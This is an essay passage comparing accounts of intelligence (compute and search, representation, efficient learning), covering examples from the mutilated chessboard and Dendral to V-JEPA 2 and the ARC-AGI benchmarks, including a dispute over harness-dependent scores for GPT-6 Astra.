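In a series of essays about this problem, Toby Ord observes that companies usually show the progress of reasoning models on charts where each step along the bottom axis multiplies the compute by ten. A straight line on such a chart means that steady progress requires exponentially growing costs. Ord also argued in 2025 that most of the improvement from reasoning training came from letting models think for longer. From OpenAI's charts, he estimated that using 100 times as much inference compute improved performance about as much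 as 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Unlike training, which a developer pays for once, longer reasoning adds to the cost of every use.

Ord is right about the cost of getting more out of a particular model, but the price of a fixed level of performance has been falling quickly. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped by a factor of 5 to 10 each year since 2023, or by an average factor of 13 in another study. Some of that drop reflects competition between sellers, so they assume that the underlying cost of computing falls by a factor of 4 each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

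The most impressive results of 2026 are also expensive. They include the work on the Navier–Stokes equations and a proposed computer-checkable proof of a conjecture about when quantum computers beat ordinary ones. If prices keep falling, such searches will become routine, and developers can use the results to train the next model, as AlphaZero's developers did with its games.

More search is only useful if the test is good enough. If a model finds a correct proof once in 100,000 attempts, and a checker wrongly accepts one bad proof in 1,000, the checker will accept about a hundred wrong proofs for each correct one. Running the model more times will produce more correct proofs, but about 99% of the accepted ones will still be wrong. Formal proofs avoid this problem because a program can check them almost perfectly, but no program can check a business plan that reliably.

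### Measuring intelligence by search efficiency

If intelligence consists of avoiding search, one might measure it by how much search a system avoids. Chis-Ciure and Levin, in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose this formula:

K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

Here τ_agent is the average amount of time, energy or some other resource that a system uses to reach its goal, and τ_blind is the amount that a searcher moving at random uses for the same task. K is 0 for a system no better than chance, 1 for a system ten times as efficient, and 2 for a system a hundred times as efficient. A system doesn't need a brain to be measured this way, and the paper's examples are an amoeba and a flatworm.

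The amoeba *Dictyostelium* finds food by following a chemical signal. Suppose the food is ten cell lengths away, or 100 micrometres. An amoeba wandering at random spreads out at 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute, so it takes about 100²/40 to 100²/30 minutes, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, to cover that distance. An amoeba that follows the signal gets there in about 100 seconds. The ratio of the two times is between 150 and 200, so K is about 2.2 or 2.3.

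On this measure, unlike on the scaling account, a faster processor running the same program would be no more intelligent. If every step takes half as long, the random searcher speeds up as much as the amoeba does, and K stays the same.

K also depends on things that have nothing to do with the amoeba. If the food were ten times further away and the signal still reached that far, the directed trip would take ten times as long, but random wandering would take a hundred times as long. K would rise to about 3.2, even though the cell and its method were the same. A pocket calculator has an even higher K, about 20, because it adds two 20-digit numbers at once, whereas someone guessing at random would need around 10²⁰ attempts.

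The flatworm estimate depends even more heavily on its assumptions. When researchers put flatworms in a barium solution, most of the worms lose their heads, but within 37 days they grow new ones that tolerate barium. About 2,700 genes change their activity. Chis-Ciure and Levin assume that the worm needed one particular combination of ten of these genes, out of 5.6 × 10²⁷ possibilities, and that 100,000 stem cells each try one combination every 30 hours. Random search would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, which gives a K of 21. But nobody knows whether the number is ten. With five genes K would be about 9, and with twenty it would be about 44. They also assume that only one combination works. If a million combinations worked, K would fall by 6.

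They accept that K is only as good as its baseline, but argue that using the formula at least requires researchers to state their assumptions. This helps when two systems face the same problem, because subtracting one K from the other cancels the baseline and leaves the ratio of the resources they used, though researchers could compare those resources without K. Across different problems, K mostly measures how badly a random searcher would do, so it can't show that a flatworm is more intelligent than an amoeba.

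### Problems without shortcuts

The no-free-lunch theorems limit what any searcher or learner can achieve, and they make precise Newell and Simon's remark about randomly scattered solutions. Suppose a learner has seen some examples and must guess yes or no for three new ones. There are eight possible sets of answers. If all eight are equally likely, every method of guessing, from flipping a coin to using the most sophisticated neural network, gets 1.5 right on average.

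So no method is general in the sense of working well in every conceivable world. A method does well if its inductive bias, its preference for some generalisations over others that fit the same data, suits the world it is in. The theorems show that no amount of compute can replace a suitable bias. They don't refute the third premise of the scaling account, because the real world has plenty of regularities.

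Other limits apply even where there is plenty of order. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no method solves all cases of such a problem in a reasonable time. For example, finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a long list of conditions may require up to 2ⁿ attempts. By trying every combination, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more variables.

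These results are about the worst cases, and many practical cases are easier. In 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip, an instance of the NP-hard travelling-salesman problem, even though there were far too many routes to list. The limits on the worst cases may also be looser than people think. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow the best methods must be. If one holds up, some very hard problems will have faster solutions than expected, but it would not make them easy.

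### The argument that human-like AI is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that nobody can feasibly create human-like intelligence by learning from data. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect records of situations and of what people do in them, and can use any learning method, present or future. Her task is to find a program, no longer than a set limit, that picks humanly possible behaviour noticeably more often than chance would. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

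1. Consider a second task. Someone can draw examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers. Either a short program predicts every answer or no short program does meaningfully better than a coin, and she has to work out which.
2. This second task is known to be intractable.
3. If Dr Ingenia had a method that worked, it would solve the second task as well. One could run it on the examples and see whether the resulting program beat chance.
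4. Dr Ingenia's task is therefore intractable too.

They conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that look like human minds but are almost certainly nothing like them.

Guerzhoy (2024) explains in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the mistake is in the third step. Dr Ingenia needs a method that works on human behaviour, but the second task requires one that works on any examples, including ones that a code-maker designed to be unpredictable. Human behaviour is much more orderly than those examples. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, for instance, and their sentences mostly obey grammar. A method could take advantage of this order and still fail on the code-maker's examples.

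Guerzhoy also points out that the proof uses no facts about people. Replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs" would prove in the same way that no computer can learn to classify pictures, though computers have done this well since 2012. The same argument would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

One could defend the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, including a code-maker's, so their behaviour must include the unpredictable cases. Guerzhoy replies that people can't do much of this computation in their heads. If they use pen and paper, and the records include what they write, the learning problem may become much easier.

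Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof, but he doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that something can be possible in principle but hopeless in practice. They also say that current systems' success will not scale up to more complex situations. That may be true, but showing it would take evidence about human behaviour, which the theorem doesn't provide.

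### Whether search supports the scaling account

Genewein and colleagues start from the idea that more compute means more search, and then concede that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently. Chess suggests how to combine these claims. A system with good judgement can consider fewer options at each step, so the same increase in compute lets it look further ahead. By the formula for looking ahead, a thousandfold increase in speed adds about two steps if a system has to consider 35 options at each one, four if it has to consider six, and ten if it can narrow them down to two.

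AlphaZero acquired its judgement through compute, by playing millions of games against itself, as a supporter of scaling can point out. But no amount of extra speed would have given Deep Blue that judgement, because it had no method for learning from its searches in this way. The second premise should therefore say that more processing gives more intelligence at a rate that depends on how well the system chooses what to process.

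The strongest version of the scaling account would need a general method for turning compute into good judgement in any field. AlphaZero's method works in games because the rules determine who won. Reasoning models have improved quickly at mathematics with formal proofs and software with thorough tests because results there can be checked in a similar way. But there is no quick and reliable test for whether a scientific question is worth asking, so a system that generates a million questions still needs another way to choose among them.

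## Intelligence as representation

For Newell and Simon, changing the description of a problem was one of several ways to cut down a search, but other researchers consider it the most important. A representation is the form in which a system encodes a problem or the world, and it determines what the system can compute easily. On this account, a mind is intelligent mainly because it encodes things well, and a badly encoded problem can stay unsolved after almost any amount of processing.

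### The mutilated chessboard

Suppose somebody cuts two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard, leaving 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover the remaining squares? One could try different arrangements, but there are a huge number of them (an intact board has 12,988,816 coverings), and a failed attempt rules out very little.

Dominoes cannot cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed, and the colours of the squares show why. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so after 30 dominoes the two squares left have the same colour, and no domino can cover both. The proof is just as short for a board a thousand squares wide.

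In *A Tough Nut for Proof Procedures* (1964), McCarthy conjectured that this puzzle would be very difficult for theorem-proving programs. Its rules are easy to write in formal logic, but the counting argument is not easily expressed that way. McCarthy offered the puzzle as a challenge to optimists who expected general proof procedures to find significant theorems.

He was right, at least about the most popular procedure, resolution, which combines statements such as "A or B" and "not A, or C" into "B or C". The usual encoding of the puzzle has one true-or-false variable for every position a domino could occupy. Mathematicians have proved that the length of any resolution proof from this encoding grows exponentially with the size of the board. *Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) reports that Kissat, a leading program of this kind, wrote a proof with over 65 million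 statements for a board only 20 squares wide.

Bryant and his colleagues got far shorter proofs by adding variables that keep a count. If each white square is worth 1 and each black square 2, every domino covers a total of 3, so dominoes can only cover a board whose total is divisible by three. A board with 32 white squares and 30 black ones has a total of 92, which is not divisible by three. Their proof goes through the board column by column, tracking only the remainder after dividing by three. It needs fewer than a million statements for boards up to about 140 squares wide, and the method still works on boards more than 1,000 squares wide.

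This is unusually clean evidence that representation matters. Both proofs use the same rules of inference, apart from the freedom to define new variables, and for large boards the difference between them is greater than any plausible improvement in hardware. But people devised the counters and added them, so the example shows how valuable a good encoding is without explaining how a mind finds one.

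A good encoding for one problem can also be useless for a similar one. Suppose we remove the two squares next to one corner of an intact board, along with two squares of the opposite colour elsewhere. Thirty squares of each colour remain, so counting colours reveals no problem, yet no domino can cover the isolated corner. General algorithms for pairing neighbouring squares handle every board of this kind reasonably fast. They are slower than counting colours, but they don't depend on a lucky insight.

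The encoding matters for people too. In a 1990 experiment by Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon, people solved the puzzle more quickly when alternate squares were labelled "bread" and "butter" than when the board was blank. The labels made it easier to notice that a domino always covers one "bread" square and one "butter" square, but they didn't make anyone think faster.

### Knowledge as the source of power

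Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum defended an older form of this view in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987). Their knowledge principle holds that a system performs a difficult task well primarily because of the specific knowledge it can apply, including its concepts, facts, methods and representations. They argued that general methods of reasoning do not narrow the search enough on their own.

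Their main example was Dendral, a program that Feigenbaum and others had started building in 1965 to work out the structure of molecules. In one problem, it had to find how 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and one nitrogen atom fitted together. Each kind of knowledge reduced the number of candidates:

| Knowledge used | Candidate structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
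| How many bonds each atom forms | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| Basic principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting NMR spectra | 1 |

Lenat and Feigenbaum pointed out that one could speed up a blind search 43 million times, perhaps with 43 million processors, but that it was easier to ask chemists how they solved the problem.

The example is a little less impressive than it looks. The last step, which removed over a million candidates, used a second laboratory instrument as well as rules for reading its output, so some of the credit belongs to new evidence about the molecule. But brute force can't replace the chemists' knowledge either. An ordinary computer can now easily list 43 million structures, and working out which of them would produce the observed spectra still requires that knowledge.

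Lenat and Feigenbaum also thought that intelligence needs an enormous stock of common knowledge to fall back on. In "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York", the grammar doesn't indicate who was flying, so a reader has to know about statues and air travel. They guessed that writers assume their readers know between many hundreds of thousands and a few million such facts, and they expected much of this knowledge to need explicit representation so that a program could inspect and correct it. Lenat spent decades on Cyc, a project to enter common knowledge largely by hand.

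Language models have since learned most of this knowledge from text, and they store it in billions of parameters that nobody can read like a list of rules. Lenat and Feigenbaum were therefore right about how much knowledge a general system needs, but they seem to have been wrong that people would have to enter so much of it by hand. The method that worked instead needed vast amounts of compute.

### Thoughts with parts

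Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn cared less about how much a mind knows than about the form its thoughts take. Their 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* extended Fodor's point about John and Mary into an argument against neural networks as a theory of mind:

1. People who can think one thought can also think others that combine the same parts.
2. The best explanation is that thoughts are built from reusable parts, as sentences are, and that thinking depends on how the parts are arranged.
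3. A network that merely associates patterns could learn to represent that John loves Mary without being able to represent that Mary loves John.
4. If a network did have reusable parts and rules for combining them, it would be a way of building a symbol system, and the symbols would explain the thinking.

A network that happened to handle both sentences after enough training would not refute the argument, because Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain why no normal person has only one of the two thoughts. The third step is probably the weakest, since it assumes that nothing in training would push a network towards reusable parts.

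In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested what training can do. They taught 25 people an invented language in which "dax" meant a red circle, "lug" meant a blue one, and "fep" meant doing the previous thing three times. Someone who has seen "dax fep" can work out that "lug fep" means three blue circles. Other words reversed or alternated the order of the colours. After studying 14 examples, people interpreted new combinations correctly about 81% of the time.

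Lake and Baroni then trained a small transformer on a long series of similar puzzles. The words changed their meanings from one puzzle to the next, so the network could not rely on memorised meanings and had to learn how to combine the parts each puzzle gave it. On the language that people had learned, which was new to the network, it was right about 82% of the time and made some of the same mistakes as they did. GPT-4, then the leading language model, was right at most 58% of the time.

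So an ordinary network can learn to recombine parts about as well as people on such a test, without a separate symbol system. But the network had practised thousands of puzzles of exactly this kind. On two standard tests of language-like commands and sentences, it failed every item that required a longer answer or a more complex sentence structure than any it had trained on. Fodor could have replied that the network had learned one kind of recombination, whereas people's ability carries over to new kinds of sentence.

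The language models of 2026 are much better at recombining parts than GPT-4 was. They write long programs and formal proofs, which work only if familiar parts fit together correctly in new ways. Nobody built a symbol system into them for this, although their training text is full of symbols. Their success does not show whether they use reusable parts internally, and finding out requires examining their representations.

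### Whether large models come to represent things alike

The strongest evidence that scale produces good representations comes from comparing models. Huh, Cheung and colleagues claimed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that models with different designs and training data represent things more similarly as they improve. They suggested that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they named after Plato's theory that ordinary things are imperfect copies of ideal ones.

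"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared vision models with language models using about a thousand captioned pictures. For each picture, it identified the ten others that a vision model encoded most similarly. It then identified the ten captions that a language model encoded most similarly to that picture's caption, and measured how much the two sets overlapped. Larger and better language models matched the vision models more closely, even though the language models had learned only from text.

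The best score was about 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Unrelated models would score about 0.01, since ten captions chosen at random from a thousand rarely match. The agreement is therefore above chance but far from complete, and Huh's group left open how much of the gap is noise.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect the representations in different neural networks to converge. A representation that works for many tasks has to meet more constraints, so fewer representations will do. Larger models are more likely to find the best one. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions, and this tendency is stronger in larger networks, which narrows the choice further. A larger model should therefore help, but the number of constraints it has to meet depends on how varied its training is.

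Researchers have since argued about whether the trend comes from how it is measured. Larger models have more layers and more numbers in each layer, so a close match is more likely to occur by chance. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this. Larger models still agreed more about which items are close neighbours, but most of the growth in agreement about the overall arrangement disappeared. They called the more modest claim, that models converge on which items are neighbours, Aristotelian. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the growth may have disappeared because the correction was applied only to the best-matching pair of layers, so whether models converge on the overall arrangement remains open.

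Another difficulty is that models can be alike for reasons unrelated to reality. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Untrained models, with random parameters, scored 0.864 on a measure of similarity, while trained models scored 0.612. The trained models were most alike on difficult problems, where their reasoning failed. These results show that a shared design accounts for much of the similarity between language models. They are weaker evidence against Huh and colleagues, who compared trained models of different sizes and found agreement between image models and text models.

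Even supporters disagree about what the models are converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus about what the models converge toward. Two models trained on the same misconceptions would also agree, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that without a better test of what a representation is about, researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a shared model of the world.

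### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, took a case where the right representation is known. They trained a transformer on a large number of simulated solar systems until it could predict the planets' next positions very accurately. Newton could predict orbits too, but he explained them by a force between two bodies:

F = G·m₁·m₂/r²

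F is the force, m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The same law covers falling apples and tides. To test whether the network had learned anything similar, the researchers trained it a little further on a few examples of the forces and checked how well it predicted the rest. If it already encoded orbits in terms of forces, a few examples should have been enough.

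The network predicted forces poorly, and when a program searched for the formula that best described its predictions, it produced a nonsensical law that changed with the sample of solar systems. Three leading language models of 2025 also failed to recover Newton's law from examples, though all three could have stated it.

A network can predict a planet's orbit without representing forces, because the planet follows nearly the same ellipse each time, and a network given enough of the orbit can continue the curve. Kepler described these ellipses decades before Newton explained them. The experiment shows that accurate prediction on the training task is not enough evidence of a good representation. This matters in practice, since models that did better on the experiment's probes also learned related new tasks better.

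Ziming Liu and colleagues reported an important qualification in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026). They trained transformers on similar orbits but made them predict positions as continuous quantities and added noise to the input positions. These networks learned to fit ellipses. When the researchers also limited the network to the most recent positions, it could no longer simply continue the curve and instead encoded forces, as Newton did.

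Transformers can therefore learn the better representation. But the difference came from how people chose to present the problem to the network, and those people already knew what they were looking for.

### One picture and two networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) argued against the belief that representations improve with scale. They compared networks that produce the same picture. Each network takes a point's position as input and outputs the point's brightness or colour, so running it on every point draws the whole picture.

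One set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the pictures they liked and the site produced slightly altered versions of them. Over many rounds, visitors arrived at pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple. Kumar and his colleagues then used the standard training method to make networks of the same structure reproduce these pictures point by point, and the copies looked practically identical to the originals.

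The networks were very different inside. Changing one connection in the Picbreeder skull might open its mouth or close one eye while leaving the rest intact. Similar changes to the trained network distorted the picture in ways that made no sense for a skull. Kumar and his colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it encodes what should be one piece of information, such as the symmetry of the face, separately in several places. They also call it entangled, because parts that should be independent affect one another.

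This comparison shows that correct output does not guarantee an orderly representation, but it is weak evidence about large models. The trained network only had to copy one picture, so learning what a mouth is would not have helped it, whereas it would help a model trained on millions of faces. Picbreeder visitors also had a reason to keep networks whose variations made interesting pictures, which favours orderly networks. That large models are similarly fractured is still a hypothesis.

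### Predicting in an abstract encoding

LeCun thinks language models learn the wrong representation because of what they are trained to predict. In a talk in Paris in September 2026, reported in Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he said language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence. He wants systems to learn a world model, an internal representation that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions.

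Predicting every pixel of a video is one way to learn such a model, but LeCun considers it wasteful. If a car drives past a tree, nobody can predict how each leaf will move, and a driver doesn't need to. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. In the video version, training works as follows:

1. Hide part of a video.
2. An encoder turns the visible part into lists of numbers.
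3. A second encoder turns the complete video into lists of numbers, including the hidden part.
4. A predictor guesses the numbers for the hidden part from those for the visible part, and training reduces the error.

The system can therefore leave out unpredictable details. It could also give every video the same numbers, which would make prediction perfect but the encoding useless. To prevent this, the second encoder is updated as a slow-moving average of the first, rather than trained directly to make prediction easier.

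The best published test is V-JEPA 2, which LeCun and his colleagues at Meta released in June 2025. It learned from more than a million hours of video. The researchers then trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, so that the system could also predict the effects of the arm's movements. To plan, it encodes a picture of the goal, predicts where various sequences of movements would lead, and picks the sequence that ends closest to the goal. It makes the first movement and then plans again.

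In two laboratories that were not in the training data, robot arms picked up a cup and put it down in the right place about 80% of the time, and a box about 65% of the time. A competing model that generated video did worse and needed about four minutes to plan each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2. In 2026, an updated version, V-JEPA 2.1, raised the success rate for grasping by 20 percentage points.

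These results support LeCun's claim that predicting in an abstract encoding is efficient, but they don't show that it leads to general intelligence. The robots did short tasks, the planner needed pictures of intermediate goals for longer ones, and the results were sensitive to camera position. Video models of the time, including this one, also scored close to chance on a new test of whether a scene is physically possible, which people found easy. Scale mattered too, as more video, a larger network, longer training and higher resolution together raised the average score on several recognition tests by about four points.

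LeCun left Meta to develop these ideas at his own company, AMI Labs, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. The company has raised about $1 billion but has published little that outsiders could use to judge its progress. In September, its co-founder Michael Rabbat said it was still researching and building, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»* ("Billions chase spatial intelligence"), and the company disclosed no product plans or timetable.

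Other supporters of world models think LeCun's approach discards too much information. A system that predicts only in its own encoding might ignore something important without this showing up in its prediction error. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) describes a model from a university in Abu Dhabi that also predicts in an internal representation but turns its prediction back into video, so that people can compare it with what really happens. The university reports good results on tests of physical consistency and has published the model and its code so others can check.

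### Whether good representations are what compute buys

A supporter of scaling can accept most of this and still argue that compute produces the representations. AlphaZero got its judgement from self-play, and language models learned Lenat's facts about the world from text. If enough training reliably produces good representations, they are a step in how compute produces intelligence, and the scaling account remains the better guide to what developers should pay for.

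This reply is right about where many good representations come from. But training favors a representation only for reducing the training error, and the orbit network had almost no error left to reduce, so training it a hundred times longer would have put little pressure on it to learn about forces. Changing the information available to the network did help.

The best answer for a supporter of the scaling account is to broaden the task. A network that had to predict tides, pendulums and falling apples as well as orbits would make fewer mistakes if it learned one law for all of them. Huh and colleagues give this as their first reason why models' representations converge. It seems plausible, but it means compute produces good representations when the training is varied enough to require them, so the amount of compute is only part of the explanation.

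An experiment could separate the two views. Researchers would train two networks on the same data, with the same compute, until they predicted equally well, but encourage one of them to use a better encoding, as Ziming Liu and his colleagues did. They would then test both networks on something that never happened in the training data, such as what the planets would do if the star's mass doubled. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains that such a test is needed because two representations can be indistinguishable on observed data and still imply different effects of an intervention.

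The next step would be to give the network with the worse encoding ten, a hundred and a thousand times as much compute, without changing its data or design. If it caught up on the new questions, more compute would be enough to make up for the worse encoding, and one could work out how much was needed. If its predictions of ordinary orbits kept improving while its answers to the new questions stayed wrong, the encoding would explain a difference that compute could not remove.

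A new puzzle like the mutilated chessboard would provide a similar test for reasoning models, which have the original in their training data. Researchers could pose it on larger and larger boards and measure how much a model computes before it gives a correct proof. The amount will grow rapidly with the board if the model tries arrangements, but stay about the same if it has found the right description. Repeating the test with models trained on different amounts of compute would show whether those trained on more find that description more often or only search further before they give up.

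## Intelligence as efficient learning

A reasoning model that has read the mutilated chessboard proof shows little intelligence by repeating it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that developers can make a system skilled at almost any known task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so a high score alone is no evidence of intelligence. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a learner turns its experience and prior knowledge into skill at new tasks.

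### Chollet's formula

In full, the definition is:

I = average over tasks of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)]

For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is how much we value solving it. C is a course of practice that brings the learner to that level, p(C) is its probability, and the sum covers all such courses. P is the fraction of the solution that the learner has before practice starts. E is the amount of relevant information new to the learner that it receives during practice, relative to the length of the solution.

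Generalisation difficulty (GD) measures how far the solution goes beyond the learner's starting knowledge and the simplest rule that fits its practice cases. Suppose someone learns that the answer for −0.75 is "no" and the answer for 0.15 is "yes". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are "yes", but this rule fails if the answer for −0.1 is also "yes". A learner that remembered both examples and copied the answer from the nearer one would get −0.1 right.

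Now suppose Ann and Ben learn a card game with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. Each starts with a fifth of the solution, so P is 0.2, and each hand they play offers another 0.01 of relevant information. Ann plays well after 30 hands. Ben misses much of what each hand could teach him and needs 130 hands to play equally well. With ω and θ set to 1, and success certain, their scores are:

- Ann: 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1
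- Ben: 0.5 / (0.2 + 1.3) = 0.33

Ann counts as three times as intelligent on this task, although both now play equally well. A program with the whole strategy built in would score zero, because it would have no generalisation difficulty. These quantities, like the Legg-Hutter score, depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly for a real learner.

Chollet deliberately left compute out of the formula, though he suggested adding terms for computation, time, energy or risk where those matter. If Ben could learn as much from each hand as Ann by thinking a million times harder between hands, they would score the same. So the definition doesn't contradict the scaling account, because extra compute might be what makes a learner efficient.

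*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critique written as a dialogue, doubts that intelligence reduces to learning efficiency, though it accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. One reason is that some people learn slowly but eventually solve problems that quick learners never solve. Chollet says one should only compare learners that can reach the same level, so his definition doesn't clearly rank these slow and quick learners.

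### The three ARC benchmarks

Chollet designed the first ARC benchmark to test this ability with puzzles that nobody could prepare for. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second. In one sample task, the first grid has an incomplete pattern and the second shows it completed symmetrically. The test-taker then gets a new incomplete pattern and must draw the whole output grid. The puzzles require only knowledge that Chollet thinks people have almost from birth, such as that objects persist, how to count small numbers, and what "inside" means.

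Chollet wrote that a typical person can solve most of these puzzles without practice, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of ARC as "easy for humans, hard for AI" by design. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format but requires several steps of reasoning. A typical puzzle takes a person about five minutes instead of 30 seconds.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the benchmark of the same name, a set of small video games without instructions. Players see a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nothing moves until they act. Players have to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal, and later levels combine what they learned in earlier ones. The designers aimed to reject any level that random play would win more than once in 10,000 tries.

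A level's score is the ratio of the human number of actions to the player's, squared. If a good human tester needs 10 actions and a model needs 20, the model gets 25%. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels count as zero. A total of 0.50% therefore doesn't mean that a model solved one game in 200. The model's reasoning between actions isn't counted, in keeping with Chollet's decision to leave out compute.

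| Benchmark | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Best competition entry, 2020 | About 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Competition entry, 2024 | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Best competition entry, 2025 | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 (rescored in April) | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 30.16% |
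| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% |

The July figures come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The competition entries ran under tight computing limits, so part of the improvement comes from more computing power. The methods also changed. The 2020 winner searched through combinations of hand-written operations, while the 2024 entry adjusted a network's parameters on each puzzle's own examples before answering.

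Humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games only in the sense that, for each game, at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it finished every level. The foundation considered only games that met this standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The selection rule also favours people, because it excludes any game that models solve easily but people cannot solve.

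The benchmarks were also supposed to be impossible to practise for, but developers can now train models for the first two. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the standard ARC numbering of colours, which was not in its prompt. *ARC-AGI-3* cites this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained plenty of ARC material. A developer could also have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check its own solutions, and train on the ones that worked. High scores on ARC-AGI-1 and 2 may therefore reflect the kind of skill gained through extensive training that Chollet wanted to exclude.

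### One model with two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two same-day scores for Astra, 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with a Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and returns the model's actions. With the Standard harness, Astra could keep only the notes it wrote down. The adapter also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories, using features OpenAI had designed for its models.

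OpenAI had found the same problem in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens.

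According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted such settings as long as they are general features open to all customers and testers report the settings and the cost. He objected only to harnesses designed for the benchmark, which the foundation had good reason to exclude. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness contained a strategy, supplied by people, that happened to suit some of the games.

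Astra set its record with an adapter that lets the model keep its own thoughts. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the view that the record depends on heavy prompt optimisation, which is a poor description of what the adapter does. The human testers remembered their earlier moves, so the adapter gives the fairer comparison with people. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports wrongly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness.

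A supporter of scaling can say that training had already given Astra the ability and the Standard harness just failed to use it. But extra computing during the game can't explain the difference between the harnesses. In the cases both harnesses solved, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens, and Astra still scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none".

The rival accounts can explain this result more easily. Those who emphasise search can say that a player that forgets has to repeat its exploration. On the representation account, the hidden reasoning presumably held a better model of the game than the notes did, although the notes were already good, with a compact shorthand that Astra had invented for objects, rules and plans. Those who favour structure can point out that memory is part of how a system is organised. The gap has little bearing on embodiment, because the model had the same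 controls both times.

The gap raises a question for Chollet's account about what counts as the learner. A person who lost her memory after every move and had to rely on notes would also learn slowly, but it would be odd to call her less intelligent for it. If the learner is the model together with its memory, Astra learned these games very efficiently. On 96% of levels, Astra with the adapter used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level, and it used 51.7% fewer per level on average.

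The foundation had wrongly expected action efficiency to remain a dividing line between people and machines. It still does not call Astra generally intelligent, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings. The score is also incomplete in Chollet's own terms, because it counts experience within each game but not the experience Astra brought to it, and outsiders don't know how much Astra had practised on similar games.

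### What the scores cost

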